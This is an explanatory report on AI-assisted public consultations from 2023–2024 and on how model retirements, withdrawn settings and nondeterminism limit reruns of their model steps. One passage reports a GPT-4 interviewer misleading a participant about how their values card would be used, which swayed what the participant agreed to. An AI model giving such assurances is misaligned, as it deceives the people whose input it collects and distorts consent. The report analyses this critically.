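# The proprietary AI models behind public input pilots, and which pilots could be rerun today

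## The five pilots and what it takes to repeat one

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions, hold a conversation or summarize a document. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. In 2023 and 2024, several companies and research teams and a government ministry tried using these models in public consultations. They asked members of the public for their views, mostly about how AI systems should behave, and used the models to collect, sort or act on those views.

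Other people may want to repeat such a consultation, either to check its result or to see whether public opinion has changed. Anyone who has the forms from a paper questionnaire can easily check the result by counting them again. If a language model did part of the work, a recount also requires that model, and often a single company owns it and decides who may use it.

### The pilots

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each. Its launch post, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), asked for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, with at least 500 participants per team. Teams could choose from a list of questions, such as when an AI assistant may give medical, financial or legal advice. There were nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and the ten winners took very different approaches. One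 winner, described in *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), gathered 528 people from around the world, 327 young people and 212 people in Taiwan to set priorities for the governance of AI.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nongovernmental organisation, on Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023 they invited a sample of American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a chatbot on the rules that found broad support.

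Meta runs Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, according to Meta, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what principles should guide how generative AI (AI that produces text or images) interacts with users. In October 2024, 887 people from five other countries discussed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

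Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Collective Intelligence Project's alignment assemblies, a series of public consultations on AI, in May 2023. It collected opinions online about the social impact of generative AI that July, then brought them to workshops in Taipei and Tainan in August and September. Most people at the workshops were volunteers and the rest were invited experts, according to the ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. The organisers recruited mainly by random text message for a larger assembly on 23 March 2024, where 447 people in 44 groups discussed how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information.

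The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, differs somewhat from the other pilots because its participants discussed British politics instead of writing rules for AI. Small groups discussed divisive questions, including Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage, and a model looked for a statement that the whole group could accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports on 5,734 participants and on a repeat of the experiment in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

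Several of these projects collected opinions through Polis, an open-source platform on which participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can submit their own for others to vote on. Devine and colleagues call it a "wiki-survey" because the people who answer the survey also write it. The software uses the votes to draw a map that places people who vote alike close together, then divides the map into opinion groups. In the Anthropic project it found two. It does this with principal components analysis and k-means clustering, which are standard statistical methods older than any language model, so anyone who has the votes can repeat this part of the work on a laptop.

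### The jobs a model can do

Models can be used at almost any stage of a consultation, starting with interviews. In Democratic Fine-Tuning, one of the ten projects OpenAI funded, a chatbot put scenarios to participants and turned their answers into "value cards", short descriptions of what each person cared about, which participants could then review. Models can also transcribe speech. OpenAI reports that Rappler, a Philippine news organisation with another of the grants, had difficulty transcribing its focus groups in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon with speech recognition tools such as Whisper.

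Software can also moderate a discussion as it happens. Participants in Meta's forums met in groups of eight to ten on a Stanford platform that Meta calls AI-moderated, and Taiwan used a Stanford platform for its assembly of March 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' account of the assembly, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, describes automatic control of speaking time and order, gentle encouragement for quiet participants, and live transcripts. A timer can work without a language model, so the label "AI-moderated" alone doesn't show how much of this work a model did.

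After the discussion, somebody has to read what people said. In Taiwan's 2023 online consultation, a tool called Talk to the City sorted the comments into four clusters, and a model wrote a paragraph summarising each. Generative Social Choice, another OpenAI project, is an example of selection. According to the project list that OpenAI (2023) keeps with the teams' code, it aimed to distil many free-text opinions into "a concise slate that guarantees fair representation". The Habermas Machine drafts a statement for the group, takes in the participants' criticisms and writes a revised one.

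Unlike all of these, Collective Constitutional AI used public input to train a language model. People removed the unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as instructions, all by hand. Anthropic then fine-tuned a model on the result, which means it trained an existing model further so that its answers would fit the public's rules.

How much a later reader has to take on trust depends on the job the model did. With the recording, a reader can correct a bad transcript line by line, and with patience they can check a summary against the comments. But a statement drafted for a group has no original to compare it with, and neither does a chatbot's behaviour after training.

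### Closed models, open weights and snapshots

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a given text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and someone who has kept a copy can go on using it whatever the developer does later.

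Researchers usually reach a closed model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the vendor's servers. A vendor may improve the model behind a product several times a year under the same name, so some vendors also offer snapshots for work that has to stay comparable. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Anyone who wants to repeat a consultation needs to know that date. The published Ministry of Digital Affairs report on the 2023 comments labels its first processing step "gpt-4", but OpenAI served more than one dated snapshot under that name that year. Even when the full date is known, a closed snapshot can be used only until the vendor retires it.

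### Five things a rerun needs

Rerunning a consultation's machine steps requires the participants' input, the prompts and code, the model, its settings, and any votes people cast during the process.

The input should be as raw as possible. In Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers' moderation cut 1,127 statements to 275, so anyone who starts from the 275 accepts every decision about what to leave out. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* links to the data from before and after moderation. For a video discussion, the equivalent would be the recording or at least the transcript, which is harder to publish because it can identify the speakers.

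Prompts are the written instructions that a model receives with the input, and code passes text from one step to the next. OpenAI required its grantees to release their code as open source. But files do not always include everything the original team knew. Anthropic writes that its researchers were unsure they could have trained their models without close help from the people who invented the method.

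The model has to be the same snapshot or, if a team fine-tuned its own, the same fine-tuned weights. Settings are the choices a user makes when running or training the model, such as how much randomness to allow. Huang and colleagues trained two models, one on the public's rules and one on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same, even the random seeds, which are the starting numbers a computer uses to generate its chance decisions. Any difference in the models' behaviour therefore had to come from the rules.

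Votes can be the biggest obstacle to rerunning a pilot, and they are easy to overlook. On Polis, people vote on statements that other people wrote. Those statements don't change, so the votes remain valid in any later analysis. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people judged and criticised texts that a model had written, and each revision built on their reactions. If the model writes a different text in a rerun, the archived reactions don't apply to it. The rerun then can't go past the first draft unless researchers bring in people again or use another model to predict how the original participants would have reacted.

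### Exact rerun, substitute rerun, fresh round

Suppose that in 2023 a city asked its residents whether its offices should use chatbots. It received 100comments and used a closed model to condense them into a 200-word summary that listed privacy first among the residents' worries. Three years later, a councillor doubts the summary.

An exact rerun uses the same 100 comments, model snapshot, prompt and settings. It tests whether the model, given those instructions, produces the kind of summary the city says it did. It does not show that the summary is fair, because any bias in the model would affect the rerun too.

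If the snapshot is gone, she can do a substitute rerun, giving the same comments and prompt to a different model. If privacy comes first again, she should be more confident in the finding because it no longer depends on one company's product, though two models trained on much the same text may share a bias. If cost comes first instead, either model may have misread the comments, or the prompt may suit one model better than the other. To find out, she would have to read the 100 comments herself, which is feasible here but would be much less so with tens of thousands.

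A fresh round means going back to the residents and collecting new comments, using whatever model is available. It measures current opinion but reveals little about whether the 2023 summary was accurate, because opinions change. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that views changed often, in some cases from one day to the next. A fresh round could therefore produce a different outcome even if the original was sound.

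### Why the same model gives different answers

Even the exact rerun will probably not return the city's 200 words. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and for every position it gives each candidate a score. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) sets out the usual formula for turning the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

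Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the score of candidate *i*, *N* is the number of candidates and *T* is the temperature, which the user can often set. The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73 per cent chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1 and an 88 per cent chance at 0.5. Its chance approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero.

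Small chances of choosing a different token add up over a text. If a model gave every token of a 200-token summary a probability of 98 per cent, it would reproduce the summary word for word in fewer than 2 runs out of 100. An early difference can also change everything after it.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness in a model's output but doesn't eliminate it. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023), which dates from the months of the first pilots, reports that ChatGPT still wrote different programs for the same task at temperature zero, though less often than at the default of 1. The causes were disputed, but proposed explanations included rounding errors and the way the vendor's hardware divides up the work, neither of which an API user controls. Even short answers can vary. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) documents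 low consistency in small models on repeated multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter.

An exact rerun therefore reproduces the distribution of texts that the model tends to write from this input, and the 2023 summary was a single draw from it. The councillor should run the model perhaps fifty times. If privacy leads in 45 of the fifty summaries, the city's version was typical. If it leads in three, the city published an outlier, which can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. With a substitute model she can also make fifty new summaries, but she has only one old text to compare them with, so she cannot tell whether the two models differ or the first draw was unusual. The city could have avoided this problem by saving fifty summaries in 2023, while the snapshot was still in service.

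## How a closed model becomes unavailable

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models the company serves, so it retires old models to make room for new ones. OpenAI does the same, and few of the closed models of 2023 are still available.

Retirement is the most visible way to lose a model, but a project can also lose its own fine-tuned version, a setting it relied on, or a piece of the vendor's software. Some models were never available to outsiders.

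### Retirement dates

OpenAI and Anthropic call a model "deprecated" once they have announced that they will retire it. The model usually works until its retirement date, which OpenAI calls shutdown. After that, requests to it return an error. The table below covers closed models that the pilots used or could have used through an API. The dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns as of November 2026, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

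| Model or snapshot | Vendor announced its end | Access ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 6 months |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 June 2023 | 13 September 2024 | 15 months |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 6 November 2023 | 13 September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 4 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 2 months |
| gpt-4-0314 | 13 June 2023, final date set 26 September 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 6 months from the final date |
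| gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 September 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 6 months |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | 12 months |
| gpt-4-0613 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| whisper-1 | 26 August 2026 | 26 February 2027 | 6 months |

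OpenAI set the shutdown dates of 28 September and 23 October 2026 in advance, and by mid-November the models were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. However, its schedules contain mistakes. In April 2026 it announced an October shutdown for gpt-4-1106-preview, and a developer replied in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's forum, that the model had already become unavailable in March.

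The last row matters less than the others because OpenAI has also published the weights of Whisper, its speech recognition model. It has not published the weights of GPT-4. The "gpt-4" in the Taiwanese ministry's report could have been gpt-4-0314 or gpt-4-0613, and neither is available any more. OpenAI used to recommend GPT-4o to customers who were losing older GPT-4 models, so it is an obvious substitute for rerunning pilots that used them, but the GPT-4o snapshots are available only until 14 January.

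Outsiders often had less time to use a model than the table suggests, because providers closed some models to new users before shutting them down. OpenAI restricted gpt-4-0314 to existing users on 10 January 2024, more than two years before shutting it down, and closed gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 to new users in June 2024, three months before its shutdown. Under a similar Anthropic rule, researchers who had never used Claude Instant 1.2 could not start after 4 September 2024. People who want to check a consultation usually hear of it when the results appear, and by then the model may be closed to new users.

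Access to a model can also end on different dates in the app and the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left the API unchanged at the time (OpenAI, 2026). The app's date applies to pilots whose organisers pasted comments into ChatGPT.

### How much notice vendors give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as versions tuned for chat or programming. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. In most of the rows above, the notice met or exceeded these terms.

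OpenAI is giving the two newer GPT-4o snapshots three months' notice, three months less than its published terms require. It announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Its policy allows a faster timeline where safety or compliance concerns require one, but OpenAI cites no such concern in its list of shutdowns. It might have given less notice because it classed the snapshots as specialised variants, though that would be odd, since it gave the May 2024 GPT-4o snapshot the full six months. On 30 October, a user complained on OpenAI's developer forum about a shutdown "without required notice", and the thread still had no replies in mid-November.

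Anthropic has shortened the minimum notice it promises before retiring a publicly released model. In autumn 2024, its *Model Deprecations* policy set the minimum at six months, but a footnote gave the Claude 1 family, which included Claude Instant 1.2, only 60 days because few customers still used it. Anthropic now promises 60 days for every publicly released model.

Anthropic's retirement history shows roughly when it shortened its notice periods. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, whose retirements it announced in January and June 2025. In August 2025 it gave 76 days' notice for two Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshots, and no model since then has had more than 114 days. Claude Opus 4.5, the latest on the list, is getting exactly 60. Anthropic has kept to its current 60-day minimum, which is a third of the old one, but the policy gives no reason for the cut.

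Sixty days may be enough for a business that only has to switch its software to a newer model. A researcher may need that long just to get the data from the original organisers. The researcher may also not hear about the deadline, because both companies email their warnings to customers who are actively using the model, and a university that finished its consultation two years ago probably isn't one of them.

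The models themselves may not stay available for long either. Anthropic commits to keeping a new model available for at least a year, and it retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly one year after the date in the snapshot's name. Huang and colleagues' paper came out the year after the public vote. A team working at the same pace with Opus 4.1 could have lost access to the model before publishing its results.

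### Unreleased models and fine-tuned versions

Retirement schedules don't cover models that were never available to the public. The Habermas Machine ran on a version of Chinchilla, a language model that Google DeepMind never offered publicly. Outsiders could not use the model when the paper came out, and they still can't.

When a customer fine-tunes one of OpenAI's closed models, the customer supplies the training examples and OpenAI keeps the resulting weights on its servers. Under its current rules, OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned model when it shuts down the base model.

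When OpenAI withdrew gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 in September 2024, by contrast, it left customers' fine-tuned versions running. A developer's list in the thread *Deprecation notice* gives their shutdown date as 23 October 2026, the date OpenAI set for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models in general. That would have given them two more years than the model they were built on. Some customers in the thread were angry about losing models they had spent a lot of time adjusting.

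A team that has kept its training examples could, in principle, train a replacement. When OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would retire its older GPT-3 models, it told owners of fine-tuned versions to train new ones on newer base models, promised them support, and acknowledged that the move was "challenging". The replacement would differ from the original because the base model had changed, but the public's input would have gone through the same kind of training.

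OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which lets customers upload examples and start training without a special arrangement. It closed the platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose access on 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January.

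Since May, newcomers to OpenAI's platform have been unable to train its closed models on their own examples. This limits new public input projects as well as reruns of old ones. Previously, an outside group could collect rules from residents, write example answers that follow them, and train a closed model on those answers without asking the vendor for help. The group can still put the residents' rules in a prompt, but that tests whether a model follows instructions it can see, not whether training has changed how it behaves without them.

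### Withdrawn settings

A model can stay in service while its vendor removes the controls that an earlier team used. In October 2026, Anthropic removed temperature, top_k and top_p from its API, three settings that affect how a program picks the next token. The top_k setting limits the choice to the *k* most probable tokens, so at a value of 1 the program always picks the most probable one. The top_p setting keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches *p*. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a top_p of 0.9 excludes the third.

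Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the new API version, 2026-10-21, to 21 October. It rejects requests that contain any of the three settings. Anthropic advises developers to leave them out and guide the model through the prompt instead.

This makes substitute reruns harder to interpret, because the temperature can change along with the model. It makes no difference to an exact rerun with Claude Instant 1.2, which had already been gone for almost two years. Suppose the city in the earlier example ran its model at temperature zero, and the model gave "privacy" a score of 2 and "cost" a score of 1 as the residents' first worry. It would have put privacy first almost every time. Now the councillor tries a new model that has the same scores but always runs at a temperature of 1. By the formula above, it will put cost first in about 27 runs out of 100. If she runs it once and gets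 cost, she may conclude that the two models rank the worries differently, when their scores are the same and only the temperature differs.

For a one-word answer, she can work around the problem with fifty runs, about 37 of which should return "privacy". A 200-word summary is harder because hardly any two of the fifty will match, so there is no majority text. She would have to use her own judgement to decide which worry each summary treats as the main one. Following Anthropic's advice to prompt for consistent answers wouldn't help much either, because the prompt changes the scores themselves. The rerun would then differ from the original in its model, temperature and instructions.

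For now, developers can still change the temperature on some models by requesting an older version of the API. Under those versions, only Claude 4.7 and later models, plus a preview model called Claude Mythos, reject a changed temperature. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommends as the replacement for Claude Instant 1.2, should therefore still accept one. But Anthropic committed to keeping Haiku 4.5 available only until 15 October 2026, so it could give its 60 days' notice of retirement at any time. Anthropic also warned in October 2025 that older API versions "may be unavailable for new users".

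Old scripts can also fail because a software library has changed. Most programs reach the API through a library that the vendor supplies, and they may install the latest version automatically. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that its Python library dropped the three settings on 20 August 2026, two months before the API did. A researcher who has the original code should also find out which version of the library it ran on.

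Other changes affect how an answer begins. With some older Claude models, a developer could write the first few words of the reply and let the model continue, to make it start with a list or a particular label. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject such requests. Anthropic also no longer lets users switch off thinking, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, on Claude Opus 5.5, so nobody can compare an old model that answered directly with Opus 5.5 doing the same.

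### Withdrawn features

Vendors also sell software for working with their models, such as tools to store prompts, manage conversations or test results. OpenAI scheduled its Assistants API, which developers used to build chatbots with saved instructions, to end on 26 August 2026. It set 30 November as the last day for reusable prompts, which customers could store on OpenAI's servers and call up by name, and for its Evals platform, which tested models on sets of examples.

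Losing a feature like this is usually an inconvenience, because a developer can copy a stored prompt into the project's own code and send it to the model another way, as OpenAI advises. But if the vendor held the only copy, the prompt is permanently lost. A published script that only calls up a stored prompt by name will be useless after November, even if the model still works and the script is open source.

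Some people look for a closed model's outputs only after it has been shut down. In an October 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum about finding old assistant prompts, one user asked for saved outputs and logs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, two years after its shutdown, and had received no answer by mid-November. Once a closed model is unavailable, old outputs are the only evidence of how it behaved, and they survive only if someone kept them.

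### What vendors offer after retirement

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, along with those of models in significant internal use from then on. On a plain reading this includes Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic had retired a year earlier. The commitment does not cover models that were made for one experiment and neither released nor widely used. This exclusion may matter for the two models Anthropic trained for Collective Constitutional AI.

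Researchers cannot run a retired model just because its developer has preserved the weights. Preservation does keep an exact rerun possible, which deletion would permanently rule out. Anthropic lists the loss of comparative research among the downsides of retiring models, and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". It gives no date or list of models, so nobody can plan a study around this.

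*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus available after retiring it in January 2026. Paying users can still choose the model in the Claude app, and others can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models. When it retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August, it said researchers could request continued access through its External Researcher Access Program. As of May 2025, Anthropic described that programme as offering free API credits for AI safety and alignment research, without access to nonpublic or experimental models. A councillor checking a summary of residents' comments might therefore struggle to qualify.

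Popularity seems to help a model stay available. Anthropic chose to keep Claude 3 Opus available partly because many users were fond of it, and when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, it brought the model back after paying users objected. The models behind a handful of consultations are unlikely to have as many defenders. Anthropic gave short notice before retiring Claude Instant 1.2 because few people were using it.

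OpenAI says some developers "may be able to provision dedicated capacity" after a shutdown, which means paying for computers reserved for their own use. It asks anyone interested to contact its sales team, but publishes no price or conditions with the offer and does not say which models it covers. This might be worth paying for if a company's product depends on one snapshot, but a researcher who wants to summarise 100 comments fifty times needs the model only for an afternoon. Even if someone did pay, the arrangement would cover only that customer, and anyone else who wanted to check the result would have to negotiate their own.

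Cloud companies that resell the models can be a second source. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service on Google Cloud set their own retirement dates, so a model missing from Anthropic's API may still be available there. OpenAI's models have also had separate retirement dates on Microsoft's Azure cloud, some later than OpenAI's and some earlier. Microsoft kept the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 until 13 February 2025, five months longer than OpenAI, but retired gpt-4-0314 on 6 June 2025, more than nine months before OpenAI did. It planned to retire gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and the April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo on 11 November 2025, nearly a year ahead of OpenAI's date. A researcher looking for an old snapshot therefore has to check each cloud.

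## Interviewing, transcribing and drafting: OpenAI's grant projects

OpenAI has retired every GPT-4 snapshot it offered in 2023, when the winners of its democratic inputs grants ran their consultations. At least two of the ten teams used GPT-4 for work that affected the outcome. One used it to interview participants, and another used it to draft rules that participants later voted on.

### The grant programme

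A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose the ten teams from applicants in 113 countries. In its call for applications, OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 14 July 2023 and required them to publish a report by 20 October. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now".

OpenAI put the teams' open-source code in a public repository, with links to the ten reports. Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the programme, wanted others to be able to reuse the methods too. At an OpenAI Demo Day in September 2023, he presented "process cards", a standard form for describing a democratic process, which he had asked the teams to fill in. He said a company considering adopting a process would need to know its inputs, outputs, side effects and evaluation criteria, but he did not list the model version.

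OpenAI rarely names a model in its descriptions of the projects. "Not stated" in the table below means OpenAI doesn't name the model, though the team may name it in its report or code. The entries for Collective Dialogues and Democratic Fine-Tuning also draw on the teams' papers.

| Project | Model named | What the model did | What the team published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Not stated | Wrote new example cases based on existing ones | Code, report |
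| Collective Dialogues | GPT-4, plus an unnamed model inside Remesh | Drafted and scored policy clauses; predicted votes | Code, data, paper |
| Deliberation at Scale | Not stated | Facilitated small video calls | Code, report |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | GPT-4 | Interviewed people; wrote values cards and stories | Code, data, report, paper |
| Aligned (Energize AI) | Not stated | Not stated | Code, report |
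| Generative Social Choice | Not stated | Wrote statements and predicted who would agree | Code, report |
| Inclusive.AI | Not stated, though the folder name mentions a ChatGPT plugin | Not stated | Code, report |
| Rappler | "Tools like Whisper" | Transcribed focus groups | Code, report |
| Ubuntu-AI | Not stated | Not stated; artists supplied training data | Code, interim report |
| Recursive Public | Not stated | Not stated | Code, report |

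The missing model names matter more for some projects than for others. Inclusive.AI compared voting methods, including quadratic voting, in which a person's votes equal the square root of the tokens they spend. Someone who spends four tokens gets two votes, and anyone can repeat that calculation in a spreadsheet. In the Case Law project, participants had an AI assistant rewrite a case and could then edit the result. A different model would suggest different cases, but participants could still correct them.

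### Democratic Fine-Tuning: a chatbot as interviewer

The Meaning Alignment Institute ran Democratic Fine-Tuning to find out which values ChatGPT should follow when people ask it difficult questions. According to its *OpenAI x DFT*, the institute wanted one fine-tuned model that would work for both Republicans and Democrats. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports on a trial with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the project and made the model, and Lowe worked there for most of the project.

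Participants first chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework. The third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech* describes the interviewer only as "a version of GPT-4", and the paper doesn't specify the snapshot either.

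Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to in a certain kind of choice and that matter to them for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with a close friend might want it to be open and to feel intimate, but only the intimacy reflects what they value. Words such as "freedom" and slogans such as "abortion is murder" do not qualify as values under this definition, because they give a chatbot little guidance.

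Few people talk about their values in these terms, so the team gave GPT-4 ways to draw those values out, such as questions about what good thing a participant's stated rule protects, a time when they had lived by the value, or a person they admired. A second prompt turned the conversation into a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. One card for the homework question, "Igniting Curiosity", listed "signs of genuine curiosity in the user". About 97 per cent of participants got a card.

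Before showing participants the new card, the software searched for similar cards from earlier participants and asked the model whether any of them expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw the earlier card and rated how well it represented them. The final collection had only 85 cards, so most of the roughly 485 people who reached this stage must have shared theirs with someone else. When the team checked afterwards, 95 per cent felt that the shared card represented them well. Still, another model might have merged the cards differently, so the total of 85 depends partly on GPT-4's judgement.

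Next, the team wanted to know which values people considered wiser than others. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a character moves from one value to another. In one, somebody who wanted to instil discipline realises that they were really hoping for a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a better way to reach it. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes for a story, the software linked its two values with an arrow, or edge.

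The result is a "moral graph", which Klingefjord and colleagues define as

$$G_m = (S, C, U, V, E)$$

Here *S* is the set of scenarios, such as the homework question, and *U* is the set of users, meaning the participants. *C* contains contexts, short descriptions such as "When advising someone in distress", *V* contains the values and *E* the edges. The whole process, Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), takes scenarios and people and produces the rest:

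$$\mathrm{MGE}: (S, U) \rightarrow (C, V, E)$$

A language model helped produce everything on the right-hand side. It wrote the contexts and the cards, and the edges come from votes on stories that it wrote.

The finished graph had 100 edges. The team used PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, to find the winning values. Suppose 40 people consider value A wiser than B, and 10 people consider D wiser than A. A simple count puts A first. PageRank puts D first, because A passes its score on to the value people judged wiser. Anyone with the graph can repeat this calculation without a language model.

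Klingefjord and colleagues argue that PageRank brings out expertise without anyone appointing experts. Their evidence is "Informed Autonomy", the value that women with experience of the abortion question expressed most often. It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is only one value, and it came up in about 13 of 60 conversations (22 per cent).

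Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants said they felt well represented, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the others. The team also ran two Polis consultations with 300 people each, one of them a repeat of Anthropic's, and its own method scored higher on every question about legitimacy that the team compared. When participants were shown where their value had ended up in the graph, 89 per cent found the position fair. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues cite the same 89 per cent as people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, since someone can consider the result fair and still prefer their own value.

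The one full transcript in the paper gives some idea of how much the interviewer influenced the answers. The participant began by calling abortion murder, and after several questions described a time in college when they thought they were pregnant. GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging people to follow another religion would violate their own faith. GPT-4 replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". The participant eventually accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked them for submitting it.

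That assurance was misleading. The team was collecting values for one model that everybody would use, and this card went into the shared graph, where a value called "Faith-anchored personal growth" beat it. A different model might have explained the project correctly, and this participant might then have refused the card. A single transcript can't show how often this happened, but it shows that the interviewer's wording could affect what people agreed to.

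The stories raise a similar problem because the team had instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the result and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by having the model write each story in both directions. If participants approve of a person who gives up discipline for curiosity and also of one who does the reverse, the storytelling is influencing their votes more than the values are.

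The team did not train a model on the graph in this trial. In a follow-up project, which Klingefjord describes in *Wise AI*, the institute raised $5,550 towards fine-tuning an open-source model. Training would then not depend on OpenAI, but the values would still come from interviews conducted by GPT-4.

### Collective Dialogues: a model that drafts rules

The Collective Dialogues team also worked with the US public, but it wanted to produce written guidelines for AI assistants. It ran its process three times, once each on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. The team used Remesh, a platform on which a moderator puts open questions to hundreds of people at once, and participants type their answers and vote on each other's (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*). Konya co-founded the company behind Remesh.

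Each run began with 250 or 300 people, who learned about the topic and discussed it on Remesh before saying what they wanted AI assistants to do. They could not vote on every answer. If 273 people answered a question, they would need about 74,000 votes to cover all of each other's answers, and a whole run collected nearly 100,000 votes across all its questions. Remesh therefore predicts the missing votes with a language model and a statistical model. Konya and colleagues do not name the language model.

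From these partly predicted votes, the team picked out the answers that had support in every part of the population. It scored each answer by its "bridging agreement":

$$b_i = \min(a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \ldots, a_{iN})$$

Here *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of group *j* that agrees with answer *i*, and *N* is the number of groups. If 85 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans agree with an answer, it scores 50. An answer that 65 per cent of one party and 60 per cent of the other agree with scores 60 and ranks higher, although fewer people may agree with it overall.

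GPT-4 summarised the highest-scoring answers and turned them into policy clauses. The team then used GPT-4 to help find the answer that best supported each clause and to rate the strength of that support from 0 to 1. They multiplied this rating by the answer's bridging agreement to get the clause's score. For example, a clause asking assistants to link to reputable medical sources got a rating of 0.8, and the answer behind it had a bridging agreement of 0.6, so the clause scored 0.48. The 0.8 came from GPT-4 and the 0.6 depended on Remesh's predictions, so checking the score requires checking both models.

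GPT-4 typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, from which the organisers chose between 7 and 15. They showed these to experts they knew personally, including doctors and UN staff, and revised the text. One doctor suggested telling the AI which medical sources to trust most, from the guidelines of medical societies down to the opinions of individual doctors. Another 250 or 300 members of the public commented on the result, and the organisers revised it again. Finally, about 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the guidelines as a whole.

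The table gives the percentage who supported each finished set of guidelines. The last column covers groups by age, gender, religion, race, education and party.

| Guidelines | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Least supportive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75 | 78 | 72 | 74 | 70 |
| Wars and conflicts | 81 | 85 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| Vaccine information | 78 | 87 | 76 | 72 | 72 |

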